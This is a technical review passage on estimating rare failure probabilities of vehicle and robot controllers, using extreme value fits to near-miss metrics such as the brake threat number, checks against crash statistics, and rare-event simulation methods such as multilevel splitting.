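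Other researchers use tail fits to improve controllers. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit a distribution to the largest costs a controller incurs during training, then adjust the controller to keep an extreme quantile of the cost below a limit. They warn that fits to a few extreme samples vary a lot, so they add reweighted samples from earlier versions of the controller to reduce this variation. A poor estimate matters less here than in a safety claim, because the engineer can test the finished controller separately.

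*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) shows how far a controller built on such fits can miss its target. The controller steers a simulated wheeled robot and refits a generalized Pareto tail at every step to decide how much distance to keep in reserve. The target violation probability was 0.1%, but the measured rate was 3.0%, or 2.7% after a correction for clustered violations. One cause the paper gives is the error from fitting each tail to a small batch of samples. The controller also simplifies the robot's dynamics at every step, so the tail fits may not explain the whole difference.

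Recent work on STL margins uses conformal prediction more often than extreme value theory. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) computes a lower bound on the margin of a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet, and allows for a limited difference between the test conditions and the calibration data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) predicts an interval for an aircraft's next airspeed and adjusts the throttle to keep the worst-case margin positive. The F-16 bound may be wrong 20% of the time. At that level, a few dozen runs include several bad ones, so extrapolation is unnecessary.

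## Tests of near-miss extrapolation on road vehicles

Road traffic is well suited to testing whether near misses can predict failures. Cars with radar and cameras record thousands of near misses, and crash statistics show how often human drivers crash. Researchers can therefore estimate a crash rate from near misses and compare it with the recorded rate, which isn't possible for a new neural controller that has no failure record.

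None of the studies below used STL. The researchers measured danger with a threat metric, a number calculated from positions and speeds to show how close a vehicle is to a crash. A threat metric can still act as a margin if its sign indicates whether the failure occurred.

### Threat metrics as margins

The best-known threat metric is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles collide if their current motion continues. Another is the Brake Threat Number (BTN), which Åsljung defines as the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the car's maximum braking. When BTN exceeds 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

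BTN fits the "always" formula well:

always (1 − BTN ≥ 0).

The margin of a run is 1 minus its highest BTN. Just before a rear-end collision, the gap shrinks to zero while the cars are still closing, so the required braking grows without limit. Every rear-end collision therefore violates the formula, which makes the probability of a violation an upper bound on the probability of a rear-end collision. Some violations don't end in a collision, because the driver steers away or the car ahead speeds up.

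Time to collision fits less well because it reaches zero at the crash and can't go lower. Every crash would have a margin of zero, which counts here as satisfying the formula, so the engineer would have to require at least some small positive time.

Time to collision and BTN also rank situations differently. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, a driver closing at v metres per second with T seconds left must brake at v/(2T) metres per second squared to avoid a crash. With 2 seconds left, a driver closing at 2 metres per second needs to brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, a BTN of 0.05. With the same time left, the BTN is 0.51 at a closing speed of 20 metres per second and 1.02 at 40, where braking can no longer prevent the crash.

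### One drive, two answers

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016) applied peaks over threshold to both metrics in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, using the same data from about 21,000 km covered by test drivers, mainly in Sweden. They selected the most dangerous moments, at least 30 seconds apart so that each came from a separate situation, and watched video of the most extreme ones to make sure the danger was real. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the report of the research project behind this study, reprints it in full along with two larger studies from 2017.

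The average driver is estimated to travel roughly 3 million km between rear-end collisions. The fit to brake threat number (BTN) gave a lower 95% confidence limit of 120,000 km, which is consistent with that estimate. The fit to time to collision had a strongly negative shape parameter, which means it had a lowest possible value. That value was between 1 and 2 seconds even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, so the fit implies that these drivers would never hit the car ahead.

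Åsljung and colleagues suggest that people's own safety margins limit how extreme the values get. Many of the lowest times to collision also came from slow traffic, where a driver approaching the car ahead can stop almost at once.

### The comparison with crash statistics

The larger test used about 250,000 km of driving, mostly in Germany and Sweden, without a rear-end collision. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) compared BTN estimates from this driving with German crash statistics. Drivers in Germany covered about 740 billion km in 2014 and had 2.4 million accidents, almost 16% of them rear-end collisions. If one of the two cars causes each collision, a driver causes one about every 3.85 million km.

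*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) used the same drive to compare three automatic rules for choosing the threshold. The table combines results from both papers. Its last column shows how much farther a test that counts only collisions would have to run without a collision to support the same lower limit.

| BTN threshold | Estimated distance between collisions | Lower limit, 95% confidence | Zero-collision test, as a multiple of 250,000 km |
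|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 3.0 million km | 1.22 million km | 15 |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km | 0.83 million km | 10 |
| 0.337 | far above 3.85 million km | 3.74 million km | 45 |
| 0.351 | over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km | 34 |

At the lowest threshold, the method's estimate from 250,000 km of driving was within about 25% of the German figure, even though the drive was only a fifteenth as long as the distance being estimated. Counting collisions over the same drive would show only that they are at least 83,000 km apart. Åsljung and Fredriksson calculate that a collision count would need about 15 million km, with five collisions, to give a similarly narrow interval.

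But the estimates depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.206 gave 1.5 million km, so the highest estimate is more than 6,000 times the lowest. The crash statistics lie inside the 90% interval in every case, but some of the intervals are so wide that this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The reduction in driving also depends on the threshold. Åsljung and Fredriksson conclude that extreme value theory needed 45 times less driving than the zero-collision test. That figure comes from the 0.337 threshold, which leaves 176 of about 130,000 peaks to fit. The interval's lower limit at that threshold is 3.74 million km, and a limit 3% higher would have excluded the German figure. With the thresholds whose estimates agree best with the statistics, the method needs 10 to 15 times less driving.

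An engineer without crash statistics would have had trouble choosing between these thresholds. The fits at high thresholds matched the most extreme observations well, but their estimates were furthest from the German figure. The fits at low thresholds agreed with the German figure but matched the most extreme observations poorly. The researchers suspect that the data mix two kinds of behaviour, because people respond differently once a situation becomes serious.

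Time to collision again implied that the drivers would never crash, even at the edge of the confidence interval, although the three automatic rules agreed more closely on its threshold than on the one for BTN. Their thresholds ranged from 2.43 to 2.48 seconds for time to collision and from 0.170 to 0.337 for BTN. Such agreement is evidence that the rules reflect the same pattern in the observed data, but that pattern may not extend to crashes.

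The German figure is also an imperfect reference because it describes average drivers. The test drivers were trained and rested, so their true collision rate is unknown. Åsljung and colleagues use this to explain the very long distances estimated at high thresholds. Some difference in that direction is likely, but 10 billion km would make the test drivers about 2,600 times safer than average. The explanation also makes it harder for the comparison to show that the method is wrong, because an estimate near 3.85 million km counts as agreement, a longer one can be attributed to good drivers, and a shorter one can be called conservative.

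### Crashes with different causes from near misses

Earlier researchers had mixed results when they compared extrapolations with known crash rates. Nilsson and colleagues describe several:

| Data | Threat metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collisions in the 100-car study, which recorded everyday driving | Time to collision | Estimated collision frequency 175 times too low |
| Cars leaving one stretch of road | Time until the car crosses the road edge | About 12 departures a year predicted, against 1.8 recorded crashes |
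| Head-on collisions while overtaking in a driving simulator | Time to collision | Close to the observed number, 9 in almost 1,300 manoeuvres |

(A car can leave the road without a recorded crash, so the second result may be better than it looks.)

The 100-car result is the most worrying for a safety claim because the error understated the risk. The near misses came from free-flowing traffic, but almost all the collisions happened in slow-moving traffic, so they mostly arose in ways the near misses did not represent. Poor radar data also left only 29 usable near misses, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from this mismatch.

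Another explanation, from Åsljung and Fredriksson, is that time to collision was the wrong metric. The same value can mean a harmless approach in a queue or an emergency on a motorway, so fitting all the values together mixes situations with very different chances of a crash. This would also explain why extrapolation worked for overtaking, where the time left directly affects whether the driver can finish the manoeuvre. For rear-end collisions, they recommend a metric like BTN, which places the failure boundary at the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.

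This answers part of the objection well. BTN puts slow and fast traffic on a more comparable scale, and it can pass its failure boundary, so the fit doesn't have to give every crash the same endpoint value. BTN also suits causes that vary in degree, such as a distracted driver looking up late. BTN is already rising when the driver looks up, and its peak depends on the delay. Near misses and crashes then have the same cause and differ only in the length of the delay.

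The reply doesn't help with causes that leave no near misses, as the researchers accept. They expect the metric to reflect small safety margins, inattention and late detection of objects, but not a driver's heart attack or the failure of one computer in a system with a backup. They say engineers have to deal with such causes separately and verify that they are rare enough.

Suppose a hidden fault caused one collision every million kilometres on average. About 78% of 250,000 km drives would contain no such collision. If the fault also caused no near misses, the analysis of such a drive would give the same lower limit of 3.74 million km between collisions, even though the true average would be less than 1 million km.

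A subtler problem is that the BTN calculation ignores changes in road grip. The researchers assumed a maximum braking of 9.82 metres per second squared, which requires a grip of about 1. On a wet road with a grip of 0.4, braking can no longer prevent a crash once BTN passes 0.4, and BTN then keeps rising until impact. On a dry road, a BTN of 0.4 is only a mild near miss. If most of the driving took place on dry roads, the observed tail could thin out smoothly through 0.4 and give little sign that crashes become unavoidable there on wet roads. Using the actual grip to calculate BTN would put the boundary in the right place, but the car would have to measure the grip.

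### Later work on thresholds and metrics

Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, address the choice of threshold directly. They use BTN with field data from Volvo vehicles, but choose the threshold by optimising several criteria together. From the fitted tail they estimate the mean time between failures, with a confidence interval. (For the braking controller, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per 10-second run corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 28 hours.)

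A rule like this improves on reading plots by eye because it makes the result repeatable and stops an engineer from picking whichever threshold gives the most favorable answer. But it can't show whether the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how the error can change along the tail, using sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars on urban roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The researchers used an existing two-dimensional version of time to collision, which includes steering as well as forward motion, and took the most extreme value for each pair of vehicles in each 20-second block. Letting the tail depend on speed and acceleration and vary between groups of data improved a standard score for model fit by 6 to 11%.

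Even so, the model overestimated near misses at severe thresholds and underestimated them at mild ones. Overestimating severe events is the safer mistake, but because the error changes direction, an engineer can't measure it at a mild threshold and apply the same correction at a severe one. The study estimates risk in traffic and doesn't measure how often Waymo's own driving software fails.

The right metric depends on the kind of crash. A review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, finds no single measure valid everywhere and recommends one-dimensional time to collision for conflicts along a lane and two-dimensional versions for crossing traffic. The recommendation for conflicts along a lane need not contradict Åsljung's results, because a metric can be good at finding dangerous moments and still be a poor scale for extrapolation.

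Some failures need their own metric. For example, the distance to the car ahead is irrelevant when an emergency braking system brakes when there is no hazard. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) proposes measuring how close the system's decision logic is to intervening at each moment. Engineers could then examine the occasions when the system almost braked, judge when braking would have been hazardous, and extrapolate from those cases. The paper demonstrates the measure but leaves validating the whole approach to later work.

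Betschinske and colleagues assess extreme value analysis alongside other ways of shortening road tests. They consider it promising and say that engineers can quantify the saving, but they find no settled criteria for choosing the metric, and the result is valid only if the theory's conditions hold. They conclude that every approach they reviewed has substantial gaps and that none can fully replace field testing. The 250,000 km drive supports this caution, since changing the metric changed the estimate from a plausible collision rate to no collisions.

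### Monitoring vehicles after release

Near-miss extrapolation may be more useful as an early warning than as a certificate. Åsljung describes a monitor for a fleet of automated vehicles on the road. It repeatedly estimates the collision rate from the fleet's near misses and stops the driving function if the estimate shows that the function is missing its safety target. The monitor uses sequential testing, which accounts for repeated looks at the data and so avoids the inflated error rate that results when a team keeps extending a failed test.

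Åsljung tested the monitor in simulation, on a cruise control with emergency braking that had to handle other cars cutting in. It stopped unsafe versions much sooner than a monitor that waited for actual failures, which reduced the risk to people. The choice of metric mattered again. The usual BTN, which predicts collisions by assuming constant acceleration, recorded four times as many failures as a version calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion. Both versions reduced the risk by similar amounts, but the retrospective one was less conservative.

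An unproven error rate does less harm in this monitor than in a safety certificate. If the monitor raises a false alarm, the company disables a safe function for a while. If it misses a fault that leaves no near misses, the company can still count collisions, as it would have done without the monitor. The danger would be that the company tests a function less thoroughly before release because it relies on the monitor to catch faults. Åsljung names a larger field test as the next step, to find out whether the monitor works as well on real roads.

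### From human drivers to a neural controller

The agreement with crash statistics is evidence that extrapolation from BTN can give roughly the right collision rate when the main causes are lapses that vary in severity, such as distraction or following too closely. A neural braking controller can have similar lapses, such as sometimes braking late. If the delay varies smoothly, its near misses should also help estimate its collision rate.

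Åsljung and Fredriksson expect automated vehicles to be easier to analyse than human drivers, because the same software drives every kilometre, is never distracted, and should move more smoothly from ordinary driving to emergency braking. They add that part of the difference between moderate and severe situations could remain if separate software handles emergencies. Milder near misses would then contain little information about how often the emergency software fails, as with a backup that brakes fully at a gap of 3 metres.

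Work has begun on applying the method to automated control. In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando uses a small public dataset to fit the tail of BTN for car following with and without adaptive cruise control. Steady car following is a much narrower task than general driving, and conventional cruise control has few of the odd failure modes of a neural network.

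The crash statistics also revealed that time to collision had failed and showed which BTN thresholds gave plausible answers. Nothing would provide these checks for a new controller. An engineer could still use BTN, which has a physical justification, but the threshold of 0.17 is harder to defend because it worked for the way a group of trained people drove.

The German comparison tested an extrapolation to about 15 times the length of the drive. For the braking controller, this is like estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from about 650 runs. Fatal accidents with human drivers may be more than 100 million km apart, which is 400 times the length of the drive, and the comparison with rear-end collisions does not test extrapolation that far.

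Testing a controller that relies on its own perception adds a problem that tests with human drivers don't have. In the field tests, the car's sensors measured the danger while a person drove, so the driver's inattention didn't affect the measurement. If the braking network fails to detect the leading car and the engineer calculates BTN from that same network's output, BTN stays at zero until impact. The researchers wouldn't find this error with their video checks, because they reviewed the most extreme peaks to remove false alarms, and a missed car produces no peak. An independent sensor would help on the road, and in a simulator the engineer can calculate BTN from the cars' true positions.

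## Using margins to steer simulations towards failures

With a simulator, an engineer can produce failures instead of extrapolating to them, and can use the margins to choose which runs to change. If a simulated run of the braking controller comes within half a metre of breaking the 2-metre limit, the engineer can change something in that run and see whether the new version fails.

Falsification uses robustness margins to search for a single failing run. Cross-entropy importance sampling uses them to find which conditions to simulate more often, and multilevel splitting uses them to select which runs to copy and restart. Cross-entropy sampling and splitting estimate the failure probability p, but falsification does not.

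### Searching for one failure

A falsification tool searches for failures by trying to minimise the margin. For the braking controller, it would simulate a combination of speeds, starting gap, road grip and braking by the leading car, then adjust these inputs to lower the margin until a run fails or the time runs out. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) names three common toolboxes for this, S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI, and notes that none of them estimates the failure probability.

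A successful search gives the engineer a concrete failure to study and fix, but little information about p. The failure might occur only when the leading car brakes as hard as physics allows, on ice, at the worst possible moment, a combination that might almost never arise in use.

A search that finds no failures doesn't bound p. The zero-failure test works because the runs are random draws from the operating conditions, whereas a search tool picks each input based on earlier margins. It could run 29,956 simulations in one small part of the input space. Scher and colleagues warn that these searches can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the inputs raises the margin even though a failure exists elsewhere. An unlucky choice of units can also make a search miss the failure every time, as in the transmission experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

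### Learning which conditions to simulate

Importance sampling draws runs from a "proposal" distribution, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in real use, and weights each run to correct for this. If the proposal makes a particular failure 100 times as likely, that failure counts as one hundredth of a failure.

The cross-entropy method uses margins to improve the proposal in stages. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tried it on a simulated car changing lanes on a motorway. In each of ten stages, they simulated 250 runs, selected the 25 with the lowest margins, and trained a neural network to make runs like those more likely in the next stage.

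The cross-entropy estimate was far too low for a rule about keeping traffic flowing. The car broke this rule in 0.36% of 100,000 plain simulations, but the estimated probability was 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The number of failures rose from stage to stage while the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the network learned to produce a small set of very unlikely failures and missed the common ones. A low margin shows that a run came close to failing, but not that runs like it are common. For the least often broken of their four rules, the margins stopped improving around the sixth stage and the method never found a failure.

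The weights correct for an odd proposal on average, provided the proposal can produce every kind of failure. But when a few runs carry almost all the weight, most estimates are far too low and a rare one is far too high. A fixed proposal in the same study, which made the car miss half of all obstacles, also gave estimates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for three of the rules and zero for the fourth.

### Multilevel splitting

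Splitting leaves the distribution of the simulator's noise alone and breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. With falling thresholds γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γₘ > 0,

p = P(ρ < γ₁) × P(ρ < γ₂ | ρ < γ₁) × … × P(ρ < 0 | ρ < γₘ).

If each factor is one in ten, six of them multiply to 10⁻⁶, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate each factor. But estimating the second factor requires runs whose margins are already below γ₁. Splitting gets them by reusing existing runs. The simplest version has four steps.

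1. Simulate N independent runs and calculate their margins.
2. Find the run with the widest margin, call that margin γ, and discard the run.
3. Pick one of the other runs at random. Copy it up to the first moment when its margin so far drops below γ, then simulate the rest again with fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all N runs fail. If this takes M restarts, the estimate of p is (1 − 1/N)^M.

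Each discard leaves N − 1 of the N runs below the new threshold, so it contributes a factor of 1 − 1/N to the product. Other versions discard K runs at a time and use a factor of 1 − K/N.

The copying step suits formulas that begin with "always", because the margin so far can only fall as the run continues. A copy that has dropped below γ will therefore finish below γ. With "eventually", the margin so far can only rise. If the car must eventually stop, for example, every run's margin so far is lowest at the start, so the algorithm would copy almost nothing and the new run could finish above γ.

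Splitting uses only the order of the margins. If the engineer squares every margin but keeps its sign, the algorithm discards the same runs, restarts them at the same moments and returns the same estimate. The relabelling argument, which shows that an extrapolated estimate can take almost any value, therefore doesn't apply to splitting. Åsljung makes a similar point about subset simulation, a closely related method that engineers have used for buildings and machine parts. Subset simulation keeps a fixed share of the runs at each stage and often generates the next batch by making small random changes to the inputs of the runs it kept.

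Two different danger measures can still rank the same runs differently. *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation* (2021), one of the papers in the thesis, tested how much this matters for a cruise control function when other cars cut in. All the threat metrics gave estimates fairly close to the rate from plain simulation, and metrics tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable did slightly better. The choice of metric matters less in subset simulation than in extrapolation from field data, because subset simulation ends with simulated collisions and only needs the metric to guide it to them. Åsljung adds that the metric's values must still be comparable between types of scenario, or the method will favour some types and barely explore the rest.

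### The ideal case

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber worked out the best precision that splitting can achieve in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011). Their application was copy protection, where a disc player must almost never mistake an unmarked file for a watermarked one. They analysed an idealised algorithm in which each replacement is a new, independent draw from all the runs that finish below the threshold, in their true proportions. They also assumed the margin has a continuous distribution, so no two runs tie.

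Under these conditions, M follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p, exactly and for any N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, and its relative variance is

p^(−1/N) − 1, or about −ln(p)/N.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the relative error is about 12% after about 14,000 restarts. Plain simulation would need about 72 million runs for the same relative error. Guyader and colleagues also give an approximate 95% confidence interval for p, from p̂ × e^(−2√(−ln p̂/N)) to p̂ × e^(2√(−ln p̂/N)), where p̂ is the estimate of p. With N = 1,000 and an estimate of 10⁻⁶, the interval would be about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

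An engineer can also skip the normal approximation behind that interval and use the Poisson distribution directly, which gives a finite-sample test. Suppose the target is p ≤ 10⁻⁴ and N is 10. For a controller exactly at the target, M has a mean of about 92 and reaches 109 less than 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore certify the controller if it takes at least 109 restarts before all ten runs fail. A controller with p = 10⁻⁵ would pass about 73% of the time, almost as often as in the zero-failure test, and the test would take fewer than 120 simulations instead of 29,956.

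The proof that no procedure can do much better than counting covers only procedures that observe independent runs from one fixed distribution. Here the engineer can also sample from the runs with margins below any chosen threshold, so there is no contradiction. If the controller had a hidden fault, it would appear in those samples increasingly often as the threshold fell.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the ideal estimate stays unbiased however many runs the algorithm discards at a time, and that for large N, discarding one at a time gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation. They call the assumption of exact draws a severe limitation in practice. The assumption holds in some special cases, such as a one-dimensional random process that must pass through each level on its way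 to the next. Once such a process reaches a level, its past doesn't matter, so restarting it there is as good as a new draw. The braking simulation's state, however, includes two speeds, a gap, the grip of the road and whatever the neural network has in memory, so two runs with the same margin so far can have very different chances of failing.

### What happens with real restarts

Copied runs are more alike than independent draws because they share a past. The engineer also needs another way to vary anything the simulator fixes at the start, such as the grip of the road. This is usually Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a small random change to the inputs, keeps it if the new margin is still below the threshold, and repeats until the run depends little on the one it came from.

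Each repeat is another simulation. *Moving Particles* (2014) uses 20 repeats per restart as a standard setting, and finds that splitting then beats plain simulation once p is below about 10⁻³. In the example with p = 10⁻⁶, the 14,000 restarts would take roughly 280,000 simulations. That is about 260 times fewer than the 72 million needed with plain simulation, if 20 repeats are enough to make the draws nearly independent.

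Some of the theory still holds without exact draws. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends the unbiasedness result to a broader class of splitting algorithms. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) studies a version that restarts one simulated trajectory at a time and shows that its estimates become normally distributed as N grows, under assumptions that rule out ties. Neither result shows how far off a single estimate from a few hundred runs might be.

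In the watermarking problem, the practical algorithm performed much as the ideal theory predicted. Driving simulations have been less cooperative.

### Four traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy built their splitting method on STL margins, storing the margin of every partial run to avoid recalculating it after a restart. In their 4-second lane-change simulation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to get around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles merge nearby. Only the car's perception is random. A statistical model, trained on 65,500 records from a real driving dataset, copies the errors of a LiDAR object detector, including its missed detections.

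They tested four rules taken from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, with N = 250 and K = 25, and repeated each estimate five times:

| Rule | Failure rate in 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (±6.2 × 10⁻³) | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (±2.1 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
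| Keep traffic flowing | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ (±3.4 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (±1.8 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 0 |

Splitting was the only method that gave a usable estimate for more than one rule. For the first three rules, its average estimate was within about 30% of the reference value.

The spread is much less encouraging. With N = 250, the ideal theory predicts a relative error between about 14% and 20% on these rules. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the actual error on the first three was between about 70% and 105%, at least four times the predicted error.

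For the rarest rule, the estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ was seven times the reference of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. The reference is uncertain, since it corresponds to about five failures in 100,000 runs, but even the upper end of its 95% interval is only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The ± figure for this rule, 1.8 × 10⁻³, can't be the standard deviation of the five estimates, because five non-negative numbers that average 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ have a standard deviation of at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. It must be some other measure or a mistake.

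The methods also used different numbers of simulations. Plain simulation had 250 runs per estimate, and cross-entropy sampling had 2,500. Splitting began with 250 and added 25 restarts at every stage. For the rule on unnecessary braking, reaching a probability of 2 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 stages, or roughly 1,700 full and partial runs. With 1,700 full runs, plain counting would be expected to find three or four failures and have a standard deviation of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, half the spread that splitting showed. The same rough calculation favours counting on the safe-distance and traffic-flow rules too. A restart takes less computation than a full run because it simulates only part of one, but these failures were probably too common for splitting to be worthwhile. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates the comparison, and plan another with equal computation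 for each method.

Ties can also stop the algorithm. When all the runs at some stage have the same margin, discarding those at the threshold leaves none to copy, which Innes and Ramamoorthy call an extinction. On the rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when K was too small or too large, so the ideal theory's advice to discard one run at a time may be poor here.

A simulator that moves in time steps easily produces ties, even when the underlying quantities are continuous. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre and a braking run drops from a margin of 1.2 metres at one step to 0.9 at the next. The algorithm copies the run up to the step where the margin is 0.9, so every copy that gets no closer to the leading car after that has a margin of exactly 0.9 metres. After several rounds of copying, a large share of the runs may descend from that one step. Yes-or-no predicates also produce ties.

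### A sampler for linear systems

The sampler that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2022 avoids much of this trouble by using more knowledge of the system. It applies to systems with linear or nearly linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and to formulas with linear predicates. The whole trajectory is then one long vector with a multivariate normal distribution, which the engineer can calculate without running a simulation.

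To draw a new trajectory whose margin meets a threshold, the sampler starts from a trajectory x that already meets it and draws a second one, v, from the full distribution. If the mean is zero, every combination x cos θ + v sin θ lies on an ellipse through both. Because the predicates are linear, the sampler can solve for the angles at which a predicate crosses the threshold. It then picks a random angle from the parts of the ellipse where the margin is acceptable, so it never rejects a draw, however rare the event. The thresholds are set so that about half the trajectories pass at each stage, so an event with probability 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 stages.

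Successive draws still depend on each other. Scher and colleagues keep every fourth draw and calculate their error bars as if the kept draws were independent, which may make the error bars too narrow.

The sampler's gains in their tests were modest. A robot that had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal failed about 7% of the time, and plain simulation took 13 seconds to estimate this rate, while the sampler took 25. When they used a finer time step, with 200 random variables and a failure rate of about 1%, the sampler took 110 seconds and plain simulation took 327, but plain simulation had a slightly smaller error.

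A harder specification, with two obstacles and two goals, shows the risk of relying on one estimate. One use of the sampler gave a failure probability of 0.027%. But in 100 batches of 10,000 plain runs, 60% of the batches had no failures and about a third had one, which implies a probability near 0.005%. If 0.027% were correct, only about 7% of the batches would have had no failures. The single estimate was probably about five times too high. Each batch took 626 seconds on average, and each use of the sampler took 333 seconds.

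Scher and colleagues also tried the method on a wheeled robot whose dynamics they treated as unknown, fitting a multivariate normal distribution to a set of simulated trajectories. They concluded that the robot's probability of hitting a tree was below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That figure may be correct for the fitted distribution, but fitting a normal distribution to ordinary runs can't establish that the real tail is so thin. The simulated LiDAR also returned false maximum-range readings 5% of the time, a kind of disturbance that makes a tail depart from the normal distribution.

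The neural braking controller is too nonlinear for the 2022 sampler. The 2023 version by Scher and colleagues works with black-box simulators, but it assumes the margin has a Lipschitz constant, which means small changes to the random inputs can't make the margin jump.

### Speedups that come from hardware

Some published speedups combine the effect of splitting with that of a faster computer. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a tool that monitors probabilistic STL requirements and uses splitting for very rare failures. On a collision-avoidance problem with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, splitting took 8.3 seconds and plain simulation took 4,200 seconds, a 506-fold speedup. But the splitting ran on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, while the plain simulation ran on a conventional processor.

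Their other benchmarks suggest how much the hardware may contribute. With 100,000 samples, the graphics processor was between about 4 and 560 times faster than the conventional one on four systems, and slower on a fifth. None of these was a rare-event test, so splitting probably explains little of the difference. The 506-fold figure compares only time, not how close the 8.3-second estimate was to the true probability. Quansah and Bonnah give 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ as the lowest probability the tool has resolved, 20 times higher than the one in the speed comparison.

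### A fault that restarts don't reach

Suppose the braking controller can fail in two ways. Small errors can build up during a run until the car brakes too late, which happens with probability 10⁻⁶. Separately, the simulator makes the distance sensor faulty at the start of a run with probability 10⁻⁴, and every run with this fault fails. The true p is just over 10⁻⁴, so the controller misses its target.

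An engineer uses splitting with N = 250. The chance that none of the first 250 runs has the fault is 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 97.5%. If none does, every later run also has a working sensor, because it branches off an earlier run at some point after the start. The algorithm steers the runs towards late braking and estimates a probability of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

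Repeating the procedure usually doesn't reveal the problem. There is an 88% chance that five repetitions would all miss the fault, and their estimates would agree to within about 24% of their average, which looks like good evidence that the method has converged.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. In the 2.5% of repetitions that draw the fault, the estimate averages about 4 × 10⁻³, roughly 40 times too high, which brings the average over all repetitions back to the true value. Unbiasedness doesn't help an engineer who runs only one repetition, or even five.

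The chance of drawing this fault depends on the number of independent starts. The engineer needs 29,956 of them, in one large batch or spread over 120 repetitions, for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. These starts alone equal the number of runs in the zero-failure test, and the restarts are additional.

Restarting simulations helps only a little if the fault can begin at any moment. If each restart simulates half a run on average, the roughly 3,500 restarts give the fault as many chances to occur as 1,750 new runs would, and about 82% of repetitions still miss it. Changing the inputs by Markov chain Monte Carlo works better, as long as each change also redraws the sensor's condition. With 20 changes per restart, the engineer would expect to draw the fault about seven times, but this takes around 69,000 simulations, more than twice as many as the zero-failure test.

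If the engineer knows about the fault, a few simulations with it switched on are enough to show that it always causes a failure. Multiplying that failure rate by the fault's probability, 10⁻⁴, gives its contribution to p, and splitting then only has to estimate the contribution from late braking. This works for faults that someone deliberately put into the simulator, but not for faults nobody knows about. For example, a network might fail to detect one unusual shape of trailer, in a simulator that picks the leading vehicle's shape at the start of each run.

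These methods can still work when failures have several causes. In Scher and colleagues' test with two obstacles and two goals, the robot could hit an obstacle or reach the second goal too late, in a ratio of about 4 to 1. Over 100 repetitions, the sampler produced both kinds of failure in about the right proportions, though in some repetitions it produced more of the less common kind. They warn that a much more probable kind of failure can hide a rarer one, and suggest splitting up the specification to look at the rarer one separately. The sensor fault is a harder case, because a run with a working sensor gets no closer to having a broken one as its margin falls.

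### The grade of each method

| Method | Grade of its claim about p | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | None | The search doesn't sample runs at random |
| Cross-entropy importance sampling | Heuristic estimate | The learned proposal may never cover the common failures |
| Splitting with exact, independent replacements | Finite-sample bound | The number of restarts has a known Poisson distribution |
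| Splitting with copied runs, including SENTIL's | Asymptotic interval | The theory describes large N and excludes ties |
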